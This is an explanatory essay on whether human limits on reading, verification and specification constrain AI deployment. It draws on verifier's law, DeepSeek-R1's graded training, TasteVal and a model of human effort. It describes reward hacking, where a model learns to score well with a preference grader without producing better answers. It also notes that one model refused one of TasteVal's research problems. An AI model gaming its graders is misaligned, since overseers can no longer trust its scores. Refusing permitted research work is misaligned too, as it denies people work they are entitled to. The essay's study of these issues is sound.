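# Do human cognitive limits bound what AI is deployed to do before it surpasses people generally?

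## What it means for human limits to bound AI deployment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some kinds of work better than the best people and other kinds worse. While that lasts, people choose which work to hand over, and they choose with limited reading speed, memory and judgement. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Some expect people to use AI for whatever it does well. Others expect human attention and understanding to limit the use of AI long before its ability does, so that people leave undone much of what AI could do, or accept work that nobody can vouch for.

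The disagreement is about *deployment scope*, the set of tasks people give AI systems to do, as opposed to the tasks the systems can do. Scope matters because, as the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues, the benefits and risks of AI arrive when people deploy it, not when developers build it. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* gives a sense of how far scope and ability can differ. It compares earlier ratings of which job tasks a language model could speed up at least twofold with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude models for. The raters had marked authorising drug refills as fully feasible, but Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for it. Across computer and mathematical occupations, the raters judged 94% of tasks feasible, while observed use of Claude covered 33%.

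The 94% counts tasks that AI could speed up, not only those it could do alone, and the ratings reflect the models of early 2023. The 33% comes from one company's product and gives half weight to tasks where a person works alongside the model. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) separates what AI could technically do, what workers have available, what they use and what they have come to rely on. Usage logs don't measure that reliance.

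*Narrow superiority* means outperforming the best people at one kind of task, as chess programs have done for decades. *General superiority* means outperforming the best people at practically all cognitive tasks. A system with general superiority would out-negotiate the best negotiator and also judge better than any board whether a company should buy its rival. No public system has general superiority. Today's models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look similar.

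In contract drafting, the best AI tools perform about as well as the best lawyers. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LegalBenchmarks.ai compared lawyers with 13 AI tools on 30 real-world drafting tasks. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a reliable first draft 73.3% of the time, against 70% for the best lawyer and 56.7% for lawyers overall. Its lead over the best lawyer means little because it amounts to one draft out of 30, but its lead over lawyers overall is more solid. Google has since replaced that model with stronger ones.

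### Does use follow ability?

One argument is that the use of AI will catch up with its abilities. AI surpasses people in particular domains first, and once it does a job there better or more cheaply, competition pushes firms to adopt it, whether or not anyone follows the details of the work. On this view, a gap like the one between 94% and 33% is a lag. Anthropic agrees, writing that the area of actual use "will grow to cover" the area of ability as adoption spreads. It also found that 97% of the tasks it observed over four successive reports were in categories that raters had judged feasible. That is limited support, because it shows only that people seldom bring Claude tasks the raters thought impossible, and the dispute is about the feasible tasks they never bring.

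Comparing countries gives better evidence. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimated how much of each country's work people could delegate to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps without instructions for each one. It compared this with Claude usage per working-age person in 101 countries. The two correlate at 0.86, and usage in middle-income countries is not detectably lower than their mix of occupations would allow. However, the study measured usage by conversations, not delegated work, and models from Claude's developer produced the ratings of what people could delegate. A limit that people share everywhere would also reduce usage by a similar proportion in every country, leaving the correlation just as high. The result is therefore evidence against explanations that vary with national income, but much weaker evidence about the role of human attention.

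The opposing argument starts from the jobs left to people when a machine does the work. People have to state what they want precisely enough for a system to do it (*specification*) and establish whether the output is correct and does what they wanted (*verification*). They also have to supervise an agent while it works, step in when needed, and answer for the result to a client, a court or a regulator. If all of this takes human time and understanding, those become scarce instead of the system's ability. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating tasks falls, but the cost of verifying them stays high because verification takes human time and experience. They use "measurability gap" for the widening difference between what agents can do cheaply and what people can afford to verify, and they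 write that "human verification bandwidth" is the binding constraint on growth.

People would still have to specify what they want from AI even if verifying its work took no effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical perfect automatic checker. People would still have to decide what counts as a correct result for the new parts of a task. If a program caught every legal error in a merger agreement, the buyer would still have to decide how much risk to take on.

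Both arguments fit the early history of AI use. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely adopted uses, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output a person can check in seconds. Models also did these tasks well early on. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) mapped AI applications onto a catalogue of work activities and found none recorded for authorising, assigning or giving orders. This could reflect a limit of answerability. The study gives accountability as one possible reason, along with human preference, organisational norms, and the possibility that handing such activities to AI would bring little benefit.

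### The limits themselves

The idea that mental limits shape what people and organisations do goes back to the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that economists of his time modelled a person who knew every option, foresaw every consequence and could compute the best choice. In 1955 Simon proposed replacing this figure with one who has only the information and computing power that real organisms have, and in 1957 he named the idea *bounded rationality*. Chess was one of his examples. A player who tried to work through every line of play would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon argued that people instead *satisfice*, which means they go through the options until they find one that is good enough. A lawyer who reads a draft until it seems sound is satisficing.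 Simon was writing about people making their own decisions, but applying his idea to people who oversee machines extends it only a little, since an overseer also has limited time to decide whether to accept, reject or look further.

Suppose a company buying a rival has AI draft the merger agreement. The buyer's lawyer faces several limits at once, and reading speed is the easiest to quantify. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. Nobody reads faster than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016. At roughly 500 words a page, reading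 88 pages once takes about three hours, with no time to think or look anything up. The true figure is surely higher, because merger agreements are full of long words, which slow readers down.

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind at one moment. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives two classic estimates of its limit, Miller's of about seven items and Cowan's of about four meaningful groups. It adds that the number depends on the material: around eight digits, close to six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. The debate is still open, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments on why some models of the limit arrive at four and others at seven. Either number is small for a reader of the agreement, where a definition on page 4 can change how an exception on page 60 affects a liability cap on page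 81. Notes and search help the reader keep track of these connections, but they also take time.

Psychologists have known since Norman Mackworth's watchkeeping experiments in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. A reviewer looking for one bad clause in a mostly good contract is in a similar position, though the figures from those experiments don't apply directly to contract review.

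People who can do the checking are also scarce, and what they charge is a rough guide to how scarce. Curl and colleagues put the median rate for a partner at a large American law firm at $1,050 an hour in 2024, so a single uninterrupted read of the agreement would cost more than $3,000. That price overstates how rare the skill is, because it partly reflects licensing rules and how hard clients find it to judge a lawyer's quality.

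People also know more than they can tell, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s. Economists call the consequence for automation *Polanyi's paradox*: people cannot write instructions for a task when they follow its rules without being able to state them. Machine learning avoids much of this problem because a model can learn from examples what no one has spelled out. The problem remains in specification and verification, where a person has to say what they want or what is wrong. beSpacific's *Benchmarking Humans and AI in Contract Drafting* quotes the drafting benchmark on the "unspoken standards" by which lawyers recognise a robust draft, since there is rarely a single correct one. The benchmark was an attempt to turn those standards into scores, so the limits of what people can state do change.

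### Which tasks, how much and how fast

A human limit could bound which tasks people attempt with AI, how much work they do with it, or how fast the work goes. In the merger example, the limit may bound which tasks the company attempts with AI but not how much work it does with it. The company may let AI draft every routine confidentiality agreement but never ask it for the merger agreement, because nobody on the staff could brief it properly or tell a good draft from a bad one.

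Or the company may use AI for merger agreements, but only for as many as its lawyers can read. If they can spare 30 hours a week and each agreement takes three, the company can handle ten a week, even when the drafts cost nothing. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes the same limit in software firms, which often budget for AI licences before they budget for checking the resulting code, so the code waits for reviewers. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical treatment of discovery by AI, states the limit generally. If producing a candidate costs *g* and verifying it costs *v* on average, a budget *B* covers at most *B*/(*g* + *v*) verified candidates. Where *v* is much larger than *g*, making generation cheaper hardly changes that number.

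Human understanding also limits how quickly a single agreement can be signed. Hiring a second lawyer doubles the number of agreements a company can handle but does little to speed up any one of them, because somebody has to understand how all its parts fit together. Curl and colleagues similarly point out that if a system instantly drafted 50 perfect provisions, the party signing them would still need time to work out how they affect its interests. If drafting once took 12 hours and reading takes 3, instant drafting cuts the job from 15 hours to 3, and faster drafting can't shorten it further.

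For simpler documents the bound is much looser. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, described a friend who had a chatbot prepare a legal document and then paid a lawyer to review it. The review took a fraction of the time and money that the friend had earlier spent on a full consultation. The newsletter replied that AI will probably make simple work such as wills cheaper.

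To say that human limits "bound" AI deployment can mean that they stop use or that they leave it unjustified. If a lawyer cannot check a merger agreement written by AI, the company may decide not to let AI write it, or may sign it anyway. The scope of deployment stays small only if use stops. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck they describe would disappear if people gave up oversight, and they note that many Americans already accept privacy policies without reading them. They suspect that these people feel they have no power to negotiate or find reading not worth the trouble. They describe their own case for keeping people involved as normative, not empirical.

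In Catalini and colleagues' model, competition makes it rational for a firm to deploy agents whose work nobody has verified, so the shortage of checking creates hidden risk rather than leaving machines idle. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an MIT Sloan article on their work, Murray notes that when companies produce more code than anyone can audit, they often ship it anyway. So although Catalini and colleagues make the strongest case for verification as the scarce resource, they also predict that firms will use AI well beyond what they can verify. In their model, verification limits the value people actually get from AI.

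### Other reasons a task stays with people

Human cognitive limits are only one possible reason that companies keep a task away from AI. The system may also be unreliable or cost too much to install, the law may forbid its use, or the organisation may not have changed its habits. Anthropic lists model limitations, legal constraints, software requirements and human verification steps together as possible reasons that AI's abilities go unused.

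Unreliability is the hardest explanation to separate from a cognitive limit, because a less reliable system also needs more checking. Narayanan, in slides on the World Bank's website, stresses the gap between capability and reliability, and remarks that AI can pass the bar exam but lawyers do not answer bar exam questions all day. Many of the Claude users who responded to the survey in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) named judgement and management as abilities AI lacks. A test could keep the same model and change only the ease of checking, for instance by giving lawyers a tool that links each clause of a draft to the negotiated term behind it. If the company then gives the model more agreements, the difficulty of checking was limiting deployment. If it does so only after getting a better model, while lawyers spend as long as before on each review, reliability is the better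 explanation.

Reviewers' fees belong with the human limit, so the rival explanation is expense on the machine side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of workers worldwide, as short of technical expertise and computing infrastructure and facing prohibitive integration costs. If those problems hold these firms back, their use of AI should rise when software vendors make installation cheap. Cheap installation would hardly change how much AI a firm uses if it has run out of people to read the drafts.

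The effect of legal rules is easier to test, because rules change on known dates and differ between neighbouring states. American states forbid people to practise law without a licence, and most restrict who may share in legal fees. Curl and colleagues compare two states that loosened such rules. Arizona kept its reform, and the number of legal businesses authorised under it rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah tightened its rules again, and the number there fell from 39 to 11. Lawyers' reading speed presumably did not diverge between the two states in those three years, so the rules affect the supply of legal services. But the counts include businesses whether or not they use AI. A proper test would compare how many contracts AI drafts in each state.

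Organisational habit should wear off with time. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the stages Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to go through, from invention to product to adoption, and then to changes in procedures, laws and norms. In medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training, and experts disagree about whether such delays will shrink. If habit is what limits deployment, new firms without old routines should use AI for far more than established firms do, and established firms should catch up even if the models don't improve. If the limit is human reading and judgement, new and old firms should stop at about the same place.

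## Why AI overtakes people first where results are easy to check

Today's AI systems have *uneven ability*, superhuman at some tasks and weak at similar ones. They have surpassed the best people mostly at *checkable tasks*, whose results a person or a program can judge right or wrong quickly, cheaply and reliably. This is due in large part to how developers train the models.

### How automatic grading builds ability

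A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which mainly teaches it to imitate what people have written. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of this second stage. The developers gave a model problems in mathematics, programming and logic and rewarded it only for a correct result in the required format, without writing example solutions or grading its reasoning.

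For each problem the model produced 16 answers. A simple program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. The training procedure then worked out how far each answer stood above or below its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here *r* is the answer's score. Suppose all 16 answers keep to the format, 4 are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

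The training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 graded answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total. A person grading one a minute would need more than 40 working years. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average entrant's.

The same project ran into trouble where grading was slow or unreliable. Testing a change to a large piece of software takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little of this training on software engineering, and the model improved little there on its predecessor. For writing, the team could not build a dependable grader. A second model can predict which of two answers people would prefer, but the longer training relies on such predictions, the more the trained model produces answers that score well without being better. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. To limit it, Guo and colleagues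 used preference scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final training stage. These comparisons are informative because the grading differed while the team, the starting model and the method stayed the same. AI has since become very good at software, which the team had expected because they saw slow grading as a problem engineers could fix.

In *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025, Karpathy writes that a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic score for each one. He contrasts this with older software, which automated whatever a programmer could specify step by step. Polanyi's paradox limited that kind of automation, whereas training on graded attempts needs only a way to recognise success.

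### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, named the idea in 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts by observing that many tasks are much harder to do than to check. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do, and some take longer to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

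According to his *verifier's law*, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side length one, meets all five, while reviewing a merger agreement for a buyer meets few of them.

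| Condition | Packing hexagons | Drafting a merger agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes, a smaller outer hexagon is better | Only partly, since buyer and seller want different terms |
| Checking a solution takes seconds | Yes | No, one careful read takes hours |
| Many solutions can go through checking at once | Yes | Only with more lawyers |
| The check closely tracks real quality | Yes | Loosely, since a flaw may come to light only in a later dispute |
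| Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Yes, by size | Roughly |

Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, works on problems like the hexagon one. Wei points out that it doesn't need to learn anything general. A good answer to a single hard, unsolved problem is worth having on its own.

People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Someone with the answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance, and someone who has written thorough tests can judge a program without reading it. As people do more of this work, AI can practise more tasks.

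Calling Wei's claim a "law" overstates it, because nobody has measured the proportionality it asserts and any unsolved task can be dismissed as unsolvable. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have set it. But he also says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, because benchmarks that didn't would have struggled to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI does well on checkable tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of how AI does on tasks that are hard to check, which are half of what the law is about. DeepSeek's difficulties with writing are better evidence about those tasks, though they come from a single project.

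### Chess, Go and the jagged frontier

Board games were the natural place for machines to overtake people first, since the rules determine who has won. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions and rating them with formulas that people largely wrote by hand. That approach worked poorly for Go because strong players struggle to explain what makes a position good. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, instead played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with the winner of each game as its only feedback. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

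With language models, the same unevenness appeared in office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which gave the pattern its usual name, reports a field experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. On 18 tasks around inventing and launching a new shoe, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. But consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on a business case designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes.

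OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show where the frontier lies now. It also measured people working with a model, not the model alone. GPT-4 helped with brainstorming and persuasive writing, which people had to grade by judgement, but hurt performance on the task with a definite right answer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if checkability alone decided where AI does well. It is probably because GPT-4 had learned mostly by imitating text and from people's ratings, which favour fluent writing. Large-scale training on automatically graded problems came later, and models then pulled ahead in mathematics and programming. So checkable tasks aren't inherently easier for AI, but became easier when developers began to use the checks in training.

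### Mathematics in November 2026

The clearest cases of AI passing the best people are now in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One is multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The textbook method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and decades of further work brought it to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall calls improvements since 1987 "small and … extremely difficult to obtain".

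On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices of complex numbers with exponent 9/4, or 2.25. Mathematicians soon re-proved the result and extended it to other number systems. By the end of the month, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had explained it for specialists. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. For two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, any method built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, while the textbook method uses a trillion.

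The second result surprised specialists more than the first. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, writes that he had expected either a further improvement or a long period without one that would make 2.25 look final: "It never occurred to me that 2.25 would be proven optimal." Anyone can test a faster method by following its steps and counting them, but a claim that no faster method exists covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so only a proof can support it. OpenAI wrote the statement that the exponent is 9/4 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

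The same OpenAI release included a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make from limited materials. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that earlier methods with a guaranteed running time could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. She counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The release also resolved the other by disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional shape to another. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*,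 notes that he had once set that conjecture as a project for mathematicians collaborating online, and that the release also settled the problem he had set for a second such project.

These results fit the thesis well, but they don't by themselves show that graded training produced them. An unnamed internal OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the disproof took, what the model's instructions were, or how much people steered it. The results also won't change much practical work soon. Maier expects the matrix result to have no effect on everyday computing, and Huiberts says the smallest shape in the Hirsch disproof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

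### Tasks that are hard to verify

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has asked experts what still separates current AI systems from ones that could automate most cognitive work. The first limitation discussed in AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* is performance on hard-to-verify tasks. The report explains that researchers can more easily produce a robust training signal where checking is straightforward, which matches DeepSeek's experience. It gives two reasons why other tasks lack such a signal. The consequences of a strategic decision can take years to appear, and even then it is hard to tell which decision caused them. Other work calls for aesthetic or intuitive judgements that people can't rate objectively. AISI suggests watching for AI wins in competitions without automatic grading, such as essay prizes.

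AISI says only that models' performance lags on such work, not that they fail at it. It mostly interviewed experts who think scaling up language models will be enough to automate most cognitive work, so its list leaves out some deeper objections. Parts of the list are also out of date. It gives people the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, but the evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models complete some software tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. Most of the experts also named a lack of original scientific insight as a major shortcoming. The autumn's proofs make that hard to maintain for mathematics, but they provide little evidence about originality in fields where nothing like Lean can confirm an idea.

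Some mathematics is also hard to check. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems that leading mathematicians had set as a challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) observes that such proofs, unlike answers to competition problems, are hard to verify without expert review. A competition answer is a number, while a research proof in ordinary prose is pages of argument that may contain a gap.

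### General models with narrow leads

Many of AI's recent leads over people belong to general-purpose models, unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that a "straightforward query to a chatbot" settled a geometry conjecture that had been open for about 80 years. The problem, which OpenAI (2026) traces to Paul Erdős in 1946, is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Claude, which people use for everyday office work, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with one of Anthropic's mathematicians. "Narrow" in *narrow superiority* therefore describes the tasks, not the machines. A firm that buys a model for work where the model beats everyone also gets its weaker abilities, through the same text box and often in the same confident tone.

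If one model does everything, its gains on checkable tasks might spread to its other tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which compares several ways of training the same base model, training on automatically graded mathematics also improved programming but did not by itself make a model good at open-ended work. Every version improved by similar amounts in mathematics and programming. A version trained on graded mathematics gained 24.4 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, although its training material contained almost no programming. But versions with nearly the same accuracy in mathematics and programming scored anywhere from 29.9 to 61.2 on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of free-form answers.

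One result in the same study fits poorly with a literal reading of verifier's law. A version trained on ordinary chat, with another model as the grader, gained 23.8 points on HumanEval, nearly as much as the version trained on mathematics. Both kinds of training may draw out skills the base model already had. If so, the match between grader and task matters less for modest gains than the law implies. It is unclear whether this also holds at the frontier, where developers do far more of this training.

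### Can a model have research taste?

Scientists often describe choosing a good experiment as a matter of taste, learned through experience. If AI has overtaken people at this too, the thesis about checkable tasks looks too narrow. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight new problems in AI research, including selecting training data and making models resistant to malicious prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

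For comparison, they recruited 24 people with experience in the relevant research, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each problem, with the same coding agent and budgets but without AI help in designing experiments. Models were compared with the best human attempt on each problem by how much computing time each needed to reach a given score. A model that matched the expert's result in 20 hours instead of 40 would be rated 2.

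Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. An average run with Opus cost $282, including the coding agent and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The interval is wide because there were only eight problems, one of which Opus refused to work on, but even its lower end is above the human standard. This lead is in efficiency, which has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Models' scores for the quality of the final result, which leave out computing time, have doubled relative to the experts' only about every 15 months.

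All of this work could be scored, however. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately made the problems easy to verify. Scoring usually took under ten minutes and gave much the same result each time. After each experiment that produced a solution, the researcher, human or model, could see its score on a sample of the test material. To find out how much this feedback mattered, they withheld the scores and the scoring method on four of the problems. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and comparing these results with the experts' is unfair to the models because the experts never faced the harder version. Both models built their own test sets in almost every run, though Opus 4.5's often predicted the real score poorly.

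An AI reviewer also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature, but the experts' submissions contained none either. The models were weaker at checking whether gains were real. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to confirm a gain.

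TasteVal doesn't cover the choice of which problem to work on, and models look weaker at the related task of proposing research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short on concrete approaches. Anthropic built a different kind of test from experienced researchers' choices within 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that human researchers match the test's labels 77% of the time.

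Both tests use human choices as the answer key, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would sometimes disagree with them and be marked wrong. An excellent idea that nobody published in 2026 would also score badly. People may therefore appear to lead on hard-to-check tasks partly because there is no good way to detect when a machine is ahead. TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring what the experiments achieved rather than whether experts liked them. Go was an earlier example of a skill that feels intuitive to the people who have it but can be learned by practice, as long as something grades the outcome.

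### What this means for deployment

Easy checking tends to make a task easier for AI to learn and its results easier for people to accept. A developer who can score millions of programs with tests can usually give the user tests too. Huiberts had not read the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture when she wrote about it, but she believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. People tend to let AI do tasks like these at about the time it becomes able to, and human limits on verification matter least where AI is furthest ahead.

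This makes it even harder to separate the effects of human limits from those of AI's unreliability. If a company lets AI write software but not negotiate acquisitions, the lack of a good check could explain both why the model is worse at negotiating and why the company can't tell how well it did. Low use of AI on hard-to-check work is therefore poor evidence that human attention limits its use. Better evidence would come from tasks where AI is demonstrably strong but checking its work still takes a lot of effort.

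Such tasks exist because the check used in training is not always available when the model is used. DeepSeek graded its model's mathematics against known answers, but someone with a new problem has no known answer to compare. A bank can train a model on thousands of old loans whose outcomes it knows, but must still wait years to learn whether today's applicant repays. In cases like the loan, people can measure how often the model is right overall but can't tell whether it is right this time. Lean's proof checker, by contrast, works just as well on a theorem nobody has proved before.

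Software tests lie somewhere in between. They run on new code as easily as on old, but someone has to decide what to test. Keles, writing about verification in programming, thinks two people would never write exactly the same tests for the same system, because people choose which facts about a program to check according to what they care about. Code can pass every test and still not do what its user wanted.

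## How much human time agents need for instructions, answers and reading

Throughout a long task, agents need people to answer questions, review their output and make decisions, such as what a program is for. *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a mathematical model from March 2026, concludes that a task twice as large takes about twice as much human effort, however good the agent is, as long as a fixed share of the task is new to the agent.

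### A model of human effort

The model treats a task as a series of *E* decisions. A decision is routine if the agent can predict what the person wants, and novel if it can't. In a merger agreement, the wording of a standard confidentiality clause is routine, while the amount of risk the buyer will accept is novel. People spend effort specifying the novel decisions, reviewing the agent's output, correcting its errors and dividing the task into pieces the agent can manage. Human effort *H* is therefore

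*H* = (*n* + *r* + *c* + *d*) × *E*

where *n* is the novel share and *r*, *c* and *d* are the average costs per decision of reviewing, correcting and dividing.

Suppose a task would take a person 100 hours without AI, 30% of the work is novel, and reviewing the work takes a tenth as long as doing it. If specifying a novel decision takes as long as making it, which is the paper's default assumption, the person spends 30 hours specifying and 10 hours reviewing. With those 40 hours, the person gets at most 2.5 times as much done per hour as without AI, even if the agent works instantly and never needs correcting. The limit is the same for a 200-hour task of this kind, which would take 80 human hours. If reviewing took no time, the limit would rise only to about 3.3 times.

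The same arithmetic appears in *Amdahl's law*, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors. If processors can share a fraction *p* of a job but must do the rest in sequence, *N* processors speed the job up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

When *p* is 0.6, ten processors make the job 2.2 times as fast, and adding more can't make it more than 2.5 times as fast. In the example above, the agent's 60 hours correspond to the shared part, and the person's 40 hours correspond to the part that more agents can't shorten.

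The paper calls its main result "essentially bookkeeping". The result follows from assuming that each decision takes a person about the same effort and that a constant share of decisions is novel. But one instruction can settle thousands of decisions, as when an engineer asks for a whole codebase to be rewritten in a different programming language. The paper acknowledges that such instructions could save a lot of effort, but predicts that the amount people must specify will keep growing almost as fast as the task.

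An agent that learned during a task would undermine the model more. If the chance that a decision is novel fell in inverse proportion to the number of decisions already made, the person would have to make about 5 decisions in a task with 100, and only about 10 in a task with 10,000. According to the paper, this is the most likely way for its thesis to fail, but current agents don't learn from a task beyond using what they have read during it.

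Even if human effort grows in proportion to the task, the effort needed per decision can fall sharply as the agent gets better at inferring what the person wants. In the paper's simulations, it falls from 1.05 when the agent can infer nothing about what the person wants to 0.06 when it can infer 99% of it. The same person could then direct about 17 times as much work. For a company deciding how much work to give agents, this reduction matters more than whether effort grows in proportion to the task.

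The paper's estimate of how often people need to check on an agent also seems too pessimistic. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without error only 37% of the time. To have at least an 80% chance that each stretch of work is error-free, a person would have to check every 22 steps. If the agent were right 99.9% of the time, the interval would be 223 steps. The paper describes check-ins as falling "only logarithmically" as agents improve, but by its own formula, cutting errors by 90% cuts check-ins by about 90%.

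### How much automatic checks save

Even a very new task can be easy to check, so the paper combines novelty with *verifiability*, or how well a machine can check the result.

| | A machine can check the result | A person must judge the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly routine | Simple bug fixes: almost no human effort | Standard reports: a person reviews them |
| Partly novel | A new algorithm with a set of tests: less human effort, but it still grows with the task | Product strategy: a person both specifies and reviews |

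The paper is inconsistent about how much human time it takes to specify novel work that a machine can check. Its formula reduces the novel share, on the grounds that an agent with good tests can correct itself, but its argument about a perfect automatic checker leaves specification time unchanged. For a 100-hour task with a novel share of 0.3, the formula with the paper's simulation values gives 8 human hours under perfect checking, a gain of 12.5 times. If specification still takes the full 30 hours, the total is 32 hours and the gain is about 3 times.

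Both claims can be true, but of different tasks. Someone who wants a faster way to multiply matrices already knows how to judge the result and lacks only a method. The agent can try thousands of methods and count the steps in each without anyone having to specify the methods. But if the buyer in a merger hasn't decided how much risk to accept, no program can check whether the agreement exceeds that limit.

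Under the paper's definition of novelty, the buyer's problem is typical, and the formula is too optimistic. People can express what they want in tests, but writing those tests is a form of specification, so the hours it takes belong in the total. Tests save people time when they already exist, for instance when a team rewrites old software that came with thorough tests.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

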